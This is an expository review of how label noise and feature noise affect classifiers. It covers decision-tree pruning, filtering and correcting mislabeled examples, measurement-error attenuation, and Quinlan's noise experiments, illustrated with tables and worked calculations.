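Pruning can make the most reliable part of the tree less accurate even when it helps overall. Weiss and Hirsh looked at the largest leaves, just enough to cover half the training examples. These leaves averaged 11.4% error without pruning and 12.9% with it, because pruning moved examples from the deleted leaves into them.

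### How errors gather in small leaves

A decision tree is equivalent to a list of conditions joined by "or", one for each leaf. These conditions are called disjuncts, and a leaf or rule that covers only a few training examples is a small disjunct. A disjunct's size is the number of training examples it classifies correctly. On the 435-example Vote data set, C4.5 without pruning grew a tree with 50 leaves, 45 of which had a size below ten. The leaves of size four or less produced 73% of the test errors but only 5% of the correct predictions.

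Label noise creates more of these leaves. Weiss and Hirsh (1998), in *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, trained C4.5 on 200 examples at a time from the chess endgame and from a set of breast cancer records. They flipped up to 50% of the labels in both the training and test data, and averaged seven runs. In these experiments, they measured a leaf's size by the number of test examples it classified correctly.

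In the chess data without added noise, leaves of size 40 or less covered 5% of the test examples but accounted for half of all the errors. With 10% label noise, leaves of size 100 or less covered three times as many examples as they did without noise. Small leaves accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors until the noise reached about 30%, when leaves of size 30 or less covered almost half the examples and accounted for half the errors. When only the training labels were noisy, small leaves accounted for an even larger share of the errors.

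Deleting all the small leaves can lower accuracy, because larger leaves then have to classify their examples. In the chess data without noise, leaves of size 100 or less covered about 20% of the examples. With two classes, a small leaf that predicts the opposite of its surroundings improves the tree as long as it is right more than half the time, even if it is far less accurate than the rest of the tree. If it is wrong for 40% of its examples, the larger leaf that would take them over is wrong for the other 60%.

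How much pruning helps depends on the noise level. Requiring at least 20 examples per node lowered the error at every noise level, but not on clean data. At 30% noise, this requirement beat C4.5's default pruning, which helped most between 10% and 20% noise.

Weiss and Hirsh's larger study repeated the noise experiments on 27 data sets, with label noise or feature noise at levels up to 50%. Unpruned trees kept growing as the noise increased, while pruned trees grew much more slowly. Pruning compensated for label noise much better than for feature noise. It also left a lot of room for improvement. On the 30 data sets without added noise, pruning achieved an average error of 17.5%, but the average would have been 15.2% if the smallest leaves, which together covered a tenth of the examples, had been as accurate as the others.

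### Rare cases that look like errors

Small leaves often describe real but uncommon cases. Weiss (1995) studied such cases in *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts*, using artificial data with five yes/no features, which allow 32 patterns. In one version, parity, the class depends on whether the number of "yes" values is odd or even. In another, voting, it depends on whether "yes" or "no" is more common. The most common patterns occurred 16 times as often as the rarest. Weiss trained C4.5 without pruning on 1,000 examples and averaged the results of five runs.

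The table shows the error rate for patterns of different frequency. The feature noise affected both training and test data, while the label noise affected only the training data.

| Relative frequency of the pattern | Parity, 5% feature noise | Voting, 30% label noise | Voting, 40% label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 20.3% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 5% | 17.5% |
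| 1 | 36.0% | 10% | 36.3% |

Label noise did little harm below 30% because even the rarest patterns had about ten training examples each, so the majority label was usually right. Weiss notes that with smaller training sets, label noise would have done harm at lower levels.

Feature noise hurts rare cases in a different way, by making common examples look like rare ones. Suppose the pattern 11111 is 100 times as common as 01111 and belongs to the other class. If the first feature is wrong in 2% of records, the data contain about two false copies of 01111 for every real one, and the tree learns the wrong class for it. When Weiss added 5% feature noise only to the training data, the trees' error rate was 6.3% on parity and 1.8% on voting. When all patterns were equally common, the same noise caused no errors.

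In practice, nobody knows which of the unusual records are labelled correctly. Among 1,000 patients with normal oxygen saturation, for example, ten might have an unusual form of pneumonia. If clerks wrongly record pneumonia for 2% of the others, they add about 20 false cases. A tree that fits all 30 pneumonia records learns twice as many false exceptions as true ones, while a tree that ignores them avoids the 20 errors but never learns to recognise the unusual form.

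More data or better features can help separate true cases from the clerks' mistakes if the true cases have something in common, such as a very high temperature, and the mistakes are random. But mistakes with a common cause also form clusters. Weiss and Hirsh cite Danyluk and Provost, who studied fault diagnosis in a telephone network and suspected that learning was hard because systematic errors looked like true exceptions.

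### Filtering out suspect examples

Filtering removes suspect examples before the final tree is grown, whereas pruning starts with a tree that wrong labels have already shaped. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, divided the training data into four parts and trained three classifiers on three of the parts: a decision tree, a linear classifier, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. The classifiers then predicted the labels in the fourth part, and the researchers rotated the parts until every example had three predictions. A majority filter discards an example if at least two predictions contradict its label, while a consensus filter requires all three to do so.

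They tested the filters on five data sets, adding label errors only between classes that people tend to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland. The table shows the accuracy of decision trees on satellite land-cover data, averaged over ten runs, with no errors added to the test labels. The second column gives the share of training labels that were actually changed.

| Noise level | Labels changed | No filter | Majority filter | Consensus filter |
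|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 85.6% | 84.7% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 80.8% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 14.2% | 75.9% | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 21.7% | 69.9% | 79.4% | 78.1% |
| 40% | 29.4% | 67.0% | 73.5% | 71.3% |

All these trees used C4.5's pruning at a stricter setting than the default, so the filters prevented accuracy losses that pruning had not. At 30% noise, the majority filter also raised tree accuracy from 81.9% to 92.6% on images of buildings and their surroundings, from 66.2% to 78.3% on images of country roads, and from 64.1% to 69.9% on credit applications.

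The filters also discarded many correct examples. The next table shows both kinds of mistake at a noise level of 20%, counting only the added errors as wrong.

| Data set | Majority: good examples lost | Majority: wrong labels kept | Consensus: good examples lost | Consensus: wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 20% | 18% | 7% | 42% |
| Credit | 25% | 32% | 7% | 59% |
| Roads | 30% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
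| Building scenes | 8% | 18% | 1% | 33% |
| Fire severity | 36% | 21% | 21% | 36% |

When errors are rare, most of the examples a filter discards are good. On the land-cover data at a noise level of 5%, the majority filter discarded 569 examples to remove 101 of the 106 wrong labels, although some of the other 468 may have had errors from the start.

Consensus would protect good examples better if the three classifiers made independent mistakes. On the land-cover data at 20% noise, the nearest-neighbour classifier alone rejected 24% of the good examples. Three independent classifiers with that rate would unanimously reject only 1.4% of the good examples, but the consensus filter rejected 7%. Some good examples are evidently hard for every classifier, probably including the rare cases.

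The majority filter did better on average, so Brodley and Friedl conclude that keeping wrong labels did more harm on these data sets than discarding good examples. They recommend the consensus filter when data are scarce and the majority filter when data are plentiful.

Filtering the fire data raised accuracy but left a classifier of little use for predicting fires. The data cover 3,833 days in a region of Australia, each labeled with a fire severity from 1 (no fire) to 8. With no noise added, the majority filter cut the training days with the mildest fires from 373 to 24 and removed nearly all of the 16 days at the two most severe levels. The trees' accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, but about 70% of all days had no fire, so a classifier that always predicts "no fire" would do about as well. The filter treated nearly every fire as mislabeled, either because the features could not distinguish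 the severity levels or because the original labels were too subjective.

### Correcting examples instead of discarding them

Filtering discards a whole record even if only one value in it is wrong. *A Comparison of Noise Handling Techniques* (Teng, 2001) compares three approaches on 12 data sets with random errors in both the features and the labels. The first was C4.5 with its usual pruning. The second discarded the examples that the first tree misclassified and grew a new tree from the rest. The third, called polishing, tried to repair those examples.

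Polishing treats each feature in turn as if it were the class and predicts it from the label and the other features. A prediction that differs from the recorded value becomes a possible correction. For each misclassified example, the method then looks for a set of corrections that leads all ten classifiers from a cross-validation to predict the right class. The table shows the accuracy on Splice, a set of DNA sequences.

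| Noise level | C4.5 alone | Filtering | Polishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 89.3% | 89.6% | 91.8% |
| 20% | 83.1% | 83.5% | 88.3% |
| 30% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 83.8% |
| 40% | 61.6% | 63.9% | 72.3% |

Filtering barely helped here, unlike in Brodley and Friedl's experiments. Their noise affected only labels, while at Teng's 10% noise level, 99% of the Splice records already had at least one wrong value. No filter could remove all of those records and leave enough data to learn from. Across the 12 data sets, polishing was nearly always the most accurate method when the differences were statistically significant. On a small data set of zoo animals with 10% noise, filtering was significantly less accurate than C4.5 alone (88.3% against 91.2%).

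Teng corrupted features and labels together, so the experiment can't show how well polishing would handle wrong labels alone. Correction also changes records to agree with classifiers that learned from noisy data, so it could turn a rare but correct record into a false example of the common pattern.

### Recent tests of filtering with tree-based models

Many more detection methods have appeared since then, but none works best on every data set. Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, combined eight detectors, three of them based on ensembles of trees, and trained a neural network to weight them according to the properties of each data set. On average, the combination only matched Confident Learning, a popular method that compares each label with class probabilities from models that did not train on that example.

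The study measured how well the detectors found wrong labels, not whether removing them made trees more accurate. It also simulated errors in an unusual way, by flipping the labels that were least plausible under a logistic regression. With two classes, the first labels to change are therefore ones that already differed from the regression's predictions, and flipping them makes them look more plausible.

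*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) tested the effect of filtering out suspected mislabeled apps, using a dataset of 870,514 apps. Its model predicts which apps Google will remove for breaking its rules. The model uses XGBoost, a program that grows many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The labels record only whether an app disappeared from the store, so they are wrong for harmless apps that developers withdrew themselves and for spam apps that Google has not yet caught.

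The researchers used three detectors. One flagged apps that were unusual for their class, one flagged apps whose nearest neighbours mostly had the other label, and one flagged apps whose label differed from a model's prediction. Removing the flagged apps never improved the model, whichever detector was used, and performance fell further as more apps were removed.

Two results suggest that the detectors found some label errors. Under the strictest standard, apps flagged by all three detectors were less than half as common as expected among removed apps that two security tools confirmed as malicious. A model trained only on flagged apps also ranked the test apps mostly backwards, with an AUC of 0.25. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random removed app above a random stable one, so guessing gives 0.5. This second result is weaker evidence, because any examples chosen for contradicting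 the general pattern, including true exceptions, would tend to produce it.

The test labels had the same flaw as the training labels, so a model that got better at predicting rule violations could still have scored worse. The experiment therefore shows that filtering did not help predict which apps disappear, but leaves open whether it would help predict which ones break the rules.

Another option is to keep doubtful examples but give them less influence. *ITBoost* (2026) applies this to boosted trees, which concentrate on the examples they currently predict worst. These examples may be mislabelled, or correctly labelled but close to the boundary between classes, and the size of the error doesn't show which. ITBoost tracks how each example's error changes as the program adds trees. If the error fluctuates without a pattern, the method treats the label as less trustworthy and lowers the example's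 weight.

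## How errors in the features do damage

The damage done by wrong feature values depends on when they occur. If a patient's test result is wrong when the classifier makes its prediction, some information about that patient is lost and no rule can recover it. If results are wrong only in the training data, future records lose no information, but the classifier may learn the wrong boundary between the classes.

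### The same noise in training and in use

Suppose blood test results follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) in each class. Ill people average +1 and healthy people average −1, both with a variance of 1. A faulty analyser adds random errors with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The class averages stay the same, but the variance within each class doubles to 2.

If half the people are ill, the best rule predicts illness for results above 0. It fails when a result lies more than one unit from its class average in the wrong direction, so

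lowest error = Φ(−1/standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This is 15.9% for accurate results and 24.0% for noisy ones. An accurate result of 1 means an 88% probability of illness. A noisy result of 1 means only 73%, because some of the people who get it have a much lower true value.

If the analyser was faulty only while the hospital collected its training data, a learner with enough data still finds the right threshold, because the two wider bell curves still cross at 0. Its error on accurate results stays at 15.9%. The only harm is that the learner needs more examples. If it puts the threshold halfway between the two class averages, it needs twice as many to place the threshold as precisely as it would without the noise.

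The threshold stays in place only because the classes are equally common. If 80% of people are healthy and 20% are ill, the best threshold is

threshold = (variance within each class / 2) × ln(0.8/0.2)

which is 0.69 for accurate results and 1.39 for noisy ones.

| Training results | Results in use | Threshold | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 0.69 | 11.2% |
| Noisy | Accurate | 1.39 | 13.7% |
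| Accurate | Noisy | 0.69 | 17.5% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 1.39 | 15.8% |

The higher threshold is correct for the faulty analyser, where a result of 1 means a 40% probability of illness. An accurate result of 1 means a 65% probability, but the classifier trained on noisy results still predicts that the person is healthy. On accurate results it misses 65% of ill people, compared with 38% for a classifier trained on accurate data. More training data from the faulty analyser would only make the classifier estimate the same wrong threshold more precisely. With a noise variance of 3 in training, the error on accurate results would be 19.2%, barely below the 20% from predicting that everyone is healthy.

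Errors that are mostly in one direction move the threshold even when the classes are equally common. If the analyser reads 0.5 too high throughout training, the threshold moves to 0.5 and the error rate on accurate results rises from 15.9% to 18.8%.

### Why a noisy feature seems to matter less

Random errors make a feature's effect look smaller than it is, which statisticians call attenuation. When a linear regression predicts an outcome from one feature, its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the feature. Errors unrelated to either leave the covariance alone and add to the variance, so

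noisy slope = true slope × variance of feature / (variance of feature + variance of noise)

In the blood test with equally common classes, accurate results have a total variance of 2, half of it within the classes and half between them. If the labels are +1 and −1, the slope is 1/2 with accurate results and 1/3 with noisy ones.

Logistic regression, the usual linear model for classification, predicts the logarithm of the odds of illness. Its slope depends on the variance within the classes, so the noise halves it here. With 20% of people ill, the log-odds are 2x − 1.39 for an accurate result x, and x − 1.39 for a noisy one. The constant stays the same because it depends on how common the illness is, which the noise doesn't affect. The log-odds therefore cross zero at 0.69 for accurate results and at 1.39 for noisy ones, which is the shift in the table.

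When a model has several features, attenuation of one coefficient can distort the others. Suppose an outcome depends on temperature alone, with a coefficient of 1, and temperature and pulse each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If the recorded temperatures contain noise that also has a variance of 1, the regression gives temperature a coefficient of 0.43 and pulse one of 0.29, although pulse has no effect. Those coefficients are best for predicting from equally noisy temperatures, but they are wrong for accurate temperatures.

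### Noise in strong and weak features

Suppose the hospital adds a second, much weaker blood test, with class averages of only ±0.2 and errors independent of the main test. If the classes are equally common and the results are accurate, a classifier using both tests has an error rate of 15.4%. Noise with a variance of 1 in the main test raises this to 23.1%, if the classifier was trained on equally noisy data. The same noise in the weak test raises it only to 15.6%. Even deleting the weak test would only raise it back to 15.9%.

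A general measure of data quality can miss this difference. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) defines the accuracy of a numerical feature as 1 minus the ratio of its average error size to its average true value. Body temperatures that average 38 °C and are off by 1 °C on average would score 97%, though errors of that size could hide many fevers.

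The harm also depends on whether other features contain the same information. *Dealing with Predictive-but-Unpredictable Attributes in Noisy Data Sources* (Yang, Wu and Zhu, 2004) discusses an artificial problem with six features, A1 to A6. An example is positive if A2 is not 3 and A5 is not 4, or if A4 is 1 and A5 is 3. When all combinations of feature values are equally common, changing A2 to a different value makes the correct rule give the wrong answer 44% of the time. The figure is 39% for A5, 6% for A4 and zero for the other three features.

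Decision trees predicted the class in this problem with 100% accuracy, but they predicted A5 from the class and the other features correctly only 35% of the time. Correction methods that rely on such predictions, such as Teng's polishing, therefore can't repair A5 reliably. Yang and colleagues also suspect that feature errors are more common than label errors in practice, because people who enter data know the class is important and take more care with it.

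### When some features are noisier than others

With more than one feature, noise in the training features can harm a classifier even if the classes are equally common. Two independent blood tests, each as accurate as the original, should get equal weight and together give an error of 7.9%. If the training results of one test contain noise with a variance of 1, the learner gives that test half the weight of the other, and the error on accurate results rises to 9.0%. If the training results of both tests are equally noisy, both weights shrink by the same factor and the error stays at 7.9%.

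Learning theorists found a much sharper version of this contrast for yes/no features. They assume that the labels are correct, that noise flips each feature at random, and that the learner must find a rule that works on accurate features. Shackelford and Volper showed in *Learning K-DNF with Noise in the Attributes* (1988) that if every feature has the same error rate and the learner knows that rate, the learner can efficiently learn any rule that consists of short checklists joined by "or". Goldman and Sloan proved in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?* (1992) that for a single checklist, the learner doesn't need to know the rate, as long as it is below one half.

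Having the same error rate for every symptom helps because every ill patient has every symptom on the checklist. If the error rate is 10%, the records of ill patients show each of these symptoms 90% of the time. The records show a symptom less often if only some ill patients have it, so the learner can detect that it isn't required.

This reasoning fails if each symptom has its own unknown error rate. A symptom that appears in 80% of ill patients' records may be a required one that clerks often fail to record, or an optional one that they record perfectly. Goldman and Sloan proved that in this case no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once the rates exceed 2ε, however much data it has. They call this noise "nearly as harmful as malicious noise", although no adversary is involved. For a target error of 5%, the limit is 10%, compared with 4.76% for malicious noise and 50% for symmetric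 label noise.

Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020), in *List Learning with Attribute Noise*, describe the idea behind the proof, which needs only two symptoms. Suppose half of all patients have a fever, half have a cough, and 20% have one without the other. There are two possible situations:

| What defines the illness | Errors in fever records | Errors in cough records |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 20% | none |
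| Cough | none | 20% |

In both situations, each recorded symptom matches the diagnosis 80% of the time, independently of the other, so the data look the same. But the correct rules differ for 20% of patients, so any rule the learner picks will be wrong about at least 10% of patients in one of the two situations.

Knowing the error rates would resolve this ambiguity, and Cheraghchi and colleagues cite efficient methods by Decatur and Gennaro for that case. When the rates are unknown, they let the learner return a short list of rules, at least one of which is accurate. In this example, the list would be "fever" and "cough". They give an efficient method for short checklists, assuming that the true features in any small group are independent of each other. For long checklists, the list of rules can grow exponentially.

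### Why complicated rules suffer more

Choosing the rule that disagrees least with the training data works when labels are flipped at random, but often fails when features are noisy. Suppose illness means having all seven symptoms on a list, every combination of symptoms is equally common, and 10% of the entries for each symptom are wrong. Of the records that show all seven symptoms, only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% belong to patients who really have them all. The rule "nobody is ill" therefore disagrees with the data slightly less often than the true rule does.

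*Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability* (Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon, 2001) proves that feature noise is equivalent to instance-dependent label noise when all combinations of feature values are equally common. For example, if the true rule requires three symptoms and 10% of entries are wrong, the label contradicts the rule in 27% of records that show all three symptoms, 8% of those that show two, and 0.1% of those that show none. The contradictions are concentrated in records where a single wrong entry changes the answer.

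Bshouty and colleagues also show how the damage grows with the number of features that act together. They write a rule as a weighted sum of parity (odd-or-even) rules, each covering a certain group of features. If every feature is wrong with probability p, noise multiplies the apparent weight of a parity of k features by

(1 − 2p)^k

Random errors in yes/no features attenuate the weights. If each feature is flipped independently with probability 10%, the weight of a single feature shrinks to 80% of its true value, but the weight of a parity of ten features shrinks to 11%, so detecting the parity takes about 87 times as much data as it would without noise. Label noise at 10% multiplies every weight by 0.8, however many features the parity combines, and requires only about 1.6 times as much data.

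### Training data noisier or cleaner than the field

Conventional advice is to train on data as noisy as the data the classifier will classify in use. The blood test with unequal classes supports this, because the best threshold for noisy results differs from the best threshold for clean ones. Training on data noisier than the data in use lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and training on cleaner data lowers it by 1.7 points. Quinlan also found that trees trained on clean data did worse than trees trained on noisy data when the data in use were very noisy.

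Mannino, Yang and Ryu (2007), in *Classification Algorithm Sensitivity to Training Data with Non Representative Attribute Noise*, tested how much it matters when training data and field data have different levels of noise. They used four data sets, covering incomes, bankruptcies, survival after heart and lung transplants, and an artificial problem. They trained five kinds of classifier on 200 or 1,000 examples: a decision tree, boosting, nearest neighbours, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which seeks the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The noise levels differed by up to 5, 10 to 15, or 20 to 25 points, with 60 pairs of training and test sets for each combination.

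The table shows how many of the 20 pairings of classifier and data set had a statistically significant change in AUC when the noise changed.

| Comparison | In all settings | In some settings | In none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data noisier than the field, against equally clean | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Training data cleaner than the field, against equally noisy | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Field data cleaned after noisy training | 11 | 6 | 3 |

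Mannino and colleagues conclude that excess training noise is worth avoiding but that overly clean training data are less of a concern. They doubt that matching the field's noise level is worth much expense. The evidence that overly clean data matter less is modest, since such data still made a difference in half the pairings, including four of the five classifiers on the transplant data. The benefit of cleaning field data is much clearer, which makes sense because cleaning restores lost information.

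The study may also underestimate the harm from mismatched noise. AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks cases, so a misplaced threshold like the one in the blood-test example would not affect it. On the artificial data, AUC was below 0.6 for every classifier even without noise, so it had little room to fall.

To the researchers' surprise, directing more noise at the important features made little difference. This is probably because noise levels varied only slightly between features, for example from 20% to at most 25%, and the gap between training and field noise was the same for every feature. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases where one important feature is much noisier than the rest.

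A more recent experiment with images supports matching the noise in the training data to the noise in the test data. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, replaced random pixels in images of handwritten digits, separately in the training and test sets. For each level of test noise, networks were most accurate when trained with about the same level of noise. However, accuracy was highest on clean test images at every level of training noise.

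### How much feature noise classifiers can survive

The same networks still worked when most of each training image was random. Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained them on three sets of small greyscale images, each with ten classes, and kept the labels correct. With 80% of the pixels replaced, the networks classified at least about 70% of the clean test images correctly on all three sets. Accuracy did not fall to 10%, the rate expected from guessing, until nearly every pixel was random.

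This happens because random replacement pulls the average of every pixel towards the same grey, which makes the differences between the classes fainter but preserves their pattern. Tahmassebpur and colleagues show mathematically that under heavy noise a very wide network assigns each image to the class whose average clean training image it most resembles. The surviving signal is proportional to the share of pixels left intact, and the random noise shrinks relative to that signal as the number of examples grows. If the share of intact pixels halves, four times as many examples restore the same ratio of signal to noise.

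In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (Karr and Ruane, February 2026), the same kind of gradual decline ends in a sudden collapse. Four classifiers had to tell whether a short piece of DNA came from an adenovirus, the original SARS virus or the virus that causes COVID-19. The training set had 5,869 simulated pieces, each 101 letters long, and the features were the frequencies of the 64 possible three-letter sequences. Karr and Ruane changed each training letter to a different one with probability q, retrained the classifiers, and tested them on 6,000 unaltered pieces.

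With no added noise, a random forest classified 86% of the test pieces correctly, a method based on Bayes' theorem 80%, a very small neural network 76% and a decision tree 74%. Accuracy fell steadily, at about the same rate for all four, until q reached roughly 0.75. It then dropped abruptly as the classifiers began to label almost everything as adenovirus, which is the correct label for a third of the test pieces.

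Karr and Ruane leave open why this happens at 0.75, and suggest that the value is specific to their setting. Simple arithmetic offers an explanation, if a changed letter is equally likely to become any of the other three. A letter that makes up a share s of a virus's DNA then makes up a share

(1 − 4q/3)s + q/3

of the noisy training data. At q = 0.75 the first term vanishes, and every letter has a share of 25% whichever virus it came from. Above 0.75 the differences between the viruses reappear in reverse. Replaced pixels never reach such a point before 100%, because their new values are drawn at random from the whole range instead of avoiding the old one.

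This would also explain why the collapse stayed at 0.75 when the researchers used longer pieces of DNA or started from training data they had already degraded. It doesn't fully explain the result when they degraded only a random selection of pieces. Agreement between the classifiers then broke down once both the share selected and q reached 0.75, even though up to a quarter of the training pieces were still intact.

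Uneven noise caused a different failure. When Karr and Ruane degraded the training data for two viruses and left the third alone, the classifiers assigned more and more of the test pieces, and eventually nearly all of them, to the third. The unaltered test pieces looked more like clean training data than like noise. The same could happen if one laboratory supplied careful records of one disease and another supplied poor records of the rest.

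### Why a little added noise can help

Engineers sometimes add noise to training inputs on purpose, because it can reduce overfitting. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained why. Regularisation means adding a penalty to the training error that discourages overly complicated rules. For a linear model that predicts a label t as wx, noise ξ with a mean of 0 and a variance of η² (here not a noise rate) changes the average squared error to

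average of (w(x + ξ) − t)² = average of (wx − t)² + η²w²

The added term penalises the squared slope. In the blood test with equally common classes, minimising the total gives w = 1/(2 + η²), which is 1/3 when η² = 1. The attenuation formula gives the same slope, so the shrinkage caused by feature noise is a form of regularisation, which can harm or help a classifier depending on the setting.

Bishop showed that small amounts of noise have a similar effect on neural networks, where the penalty is the noise variance times the average squared slope of the network's output with respect to each input. This penalty discourages steep slopes, which a network tends to have when it fits chance patterns in a small training set, because its prediction has to change sharply between neighbouring examples.

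Small amounts of noise also raise the error very little. In the blood test with 20% of people ill, training noise with a variance of 0.1 moves the threshold from 0.69 to 0.76 and raises the error by about 0.04 percentage points. Noise with ten times that variance raises it by 2.5 points, about 70 times as much. If the training set is small, the reduction in overfitting can easily outweigh the smaller increase.

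Bishop's result for networks depends on an approximation that ignores higher powers of the noise, so it fails when the noise is large. It also assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated between features, which excludes the errors of a miscalibrated sensor. Noise already in a data set is a poor substitute for noise added on purpose. Engineers who add noise usually draw new errors each time the network processes an example, but a recorded error stays the same throughout training, so a flexible network can memorise it.

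Deliberately adding noise may not be the best way to limit a model's complexity. Bishop compared it with other methods in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) and recommended an explicit penalty for most practical purposes. Noise may also stop helping when data are plentiful. In Tahmassebpur and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the best amount of training noise for clean test images was close to zero.

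## Whether label noise or feature noise does more harm

The usual view is that wrong labels do more harm than wrong feature values. Frénay and Verleysen give two reasons. An example has many features but only one label, so when one feature value is wrong, the others may still point to the right class. Features also differ in importance, and an error in a minor one changes little, whereas the label always strongly influences what the algorithm learns. They note, however, that feature noise can be worse for decision trees if it affects many features at once.

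That exception, which comes from an experiment by Quinlan, may cover a lot of real data. If a record has 39 features and one label, and clerks mistype every field equally often, nearly all the errors will be in the features. Quinlan's results can support either view of which kind of noise does more harm, depending on how one counts the errors.

### Quinlan's experiment with 551 objects

Quinlan used 551 objects, each a different description of chess positions by 39 yes/no features. Each run added noise to all 551 objects, grew a decision tree from them, then added new noise to the original objects and counted how many the tree misclassified. The noise affected either the most sensitive feature, all 39 features, or the class.

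Quinlan added noise by replacing values with random draws that could return the original value. If a feature or label has two possible values, a noise level of 10% therefore makes only 5% of its entries wrong. He chose this method because swapping every value of a yes/no feature would only invert it, which loses no information. The table shows the average error over twenty runs.

| Noise level | Most sensitive feature | All 39 features | Class |
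|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 11.9% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 18.9% | 5.5% |
| 15% | 3.3% | 24.6% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 27.8% | 9.9% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 29.5% | 14.8% |
| 40% | 7.6% | 30.3% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 8.8% | 29.2% | 21.8% |
| 60% | 9.4% | 27.5% | 26.4% |
| 70% | 9.9% | 25.9% | 27.2% |
| 80% | 10.4% | 26.0% | 29.5% |
| 90% | 10.8% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| 100% | 10.8% | 25.9% | 49.6% |

At a noise level of 10%, label noise did about twice as much harm as noise in the most sensitive feature, but noise in all the features did more than three times as much harm as label noise. At 70% and above, label noise did the most harm of the three.

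The error from noise in all features peaks at 40% and then declines. When the features are pure noise, Quinlan's stopping test rejects nearly every split, and the tree predicts the more common class for everything. Its error is then the share of the rarer class, which must be about 26% here. Around the peak, some features still pass the test, although the resulting tree is little better than random on freshly corrupted objects. Suppose a tree assigns objects to the two classes in the right proportions, p and q, but without regard to their true class. It wrongly assigns a share pq to each class, so its error is

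2pq = 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 38%

This is worse than always predicting the common class. The measured peak of 30.3% lies between the two figures, probably because the trees still contained some useful information at that noise level.

The same reasoning also explains Quinlan's finding that a correct tree grown from clean data did worse on very noisy objects than an imperfect tree grown from data with a similar amount of noise. According to Mannino and colleagues, this effect starts at a noise level of 45%. The tree grown from clean data still puts every object through all its tests, even when the results are nearly random, so its error can rise well above 26%. The tree grown from noisy data has fewer splits and predicts the common class more often. Quinlan concluded that cleaning the training features is counterproductive if the same features will be very noisy in use.

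Mannino and colleagues found that overly clean training data often made no significant difference. This does not contradict Quinlan's finding, because they tested noise levels only up to about 31%, below the range where Quinlan saw the effect.

### Counting wrong entries instead of percentages

At a noise level of 5%, each of Quinlan's features is wrong in 2.5% of the objects. The share of objects with at least one wrong feature value is therefore

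1 − 0.975³⁹ ≈ 63%

while only 2.5% of the objects have a wrong label. Dividing the errors by the number of wrong entries gives a very different ranking. This calculation assumes that the trees would make almost no errors without noise.

| Noise at a level of 5% | Wrong entries per 100 objects | Objects with a wrong entry | Classification errors per 100 objects | Errors per wrong entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
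| Most sensitive feature | 2.5 | 2.5% | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| All 39 features | 97.5 | 63% | 11.9 | 0.12 |
| Class | 2.5 | 2.5% | 2.6 | 1.04 |

Noise in all the features caused 4.6 times as many errors as label noise at the same stated level. But a single wrong label did about twice as much harm as a wrong value in the most sensitive feature, and more than eight times as much as a wrong feature value did on average.

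Another way to compare the two is to corrupt the same number of objects. Label noise at a level of 10% gives 5% of the objects a wrong label. Noise across all 39 features would put a wrong value in 5% of the objects at a level of only 0.26%. Quinlan did not test levels that low, but scaling down the result for a feature noise level of 5% suggests an error of about 0.6%, or perhaps somewhat more because the error rises fastest at low levels. Label noise at the 10% level caused an error of 5.5%.

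### Errors in the test objects

In Quinlan's comparison, the feature errors also affected both the training and test objects, unlike the label errors, so even a perfect tree would have made mistakes. A correct tree for this task has about 150 nodes, so a typical object probably goes through about six questions. At a noise level of 5%, about 14% of the test objects would then get at least one wrong answer. Not every wrong answer changes the prediction, but these answers could account for much of the 11.9% error.

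Quinlan's description doesn't make entirely clear whether the test labels were also noisy, but the results suggest that they were not. If they had been, a quarter of them would have been wrong at a noise level of 50%. No tree can predict fresh random errors, so the measured error would have been at least about 25%, but Quinlan measured 21.8%.

Up to a noise level of 40%, the error in the label-noise column is close to the share of training labels that were wrong, which is half the noise level. If the test labels were clean, a tree that reproduced all its training labels would give this result, because the test objects were the training objects with their features unchanged. The trees therefore probably memorised many wrong labels, despite the stopping test. This is an inference from the error rates, as Quinlan does not report how many wrong labels the trees reproduced.

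Larger leaves could have prevented much of this damage. A correct tree with 150 nodes has about 75 leaves, or about seven objects per leaf. When 5% of the labels are wrong, a majority vote among seven objects of the same class almost always gives the right answer. When label noise exceeds 40%, the error it causes falls below half the noise level, probably because the stopping test rejected more splits and left larger leaves. However, no change to the tree could have restored the information missing from the test objects.

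Later studies have also added the two kinds of noise to different parts of the data. *Experiments on Ensembles with Missing and Noisy Data* (Melville, Shah and colleagues, 2004) added label noise only to the training data but feature noise to both the training and test data. It also selected examples with replacement, so the same one could be picked twice, and a stated noise level of 40% affected at most about 33% of the labels. This design suits the paper's purpose of comparing methods under each kind of noise, but comparing the methods' accuracy under label noise with their accuracy under feature noise doesn't show which kind is worse.

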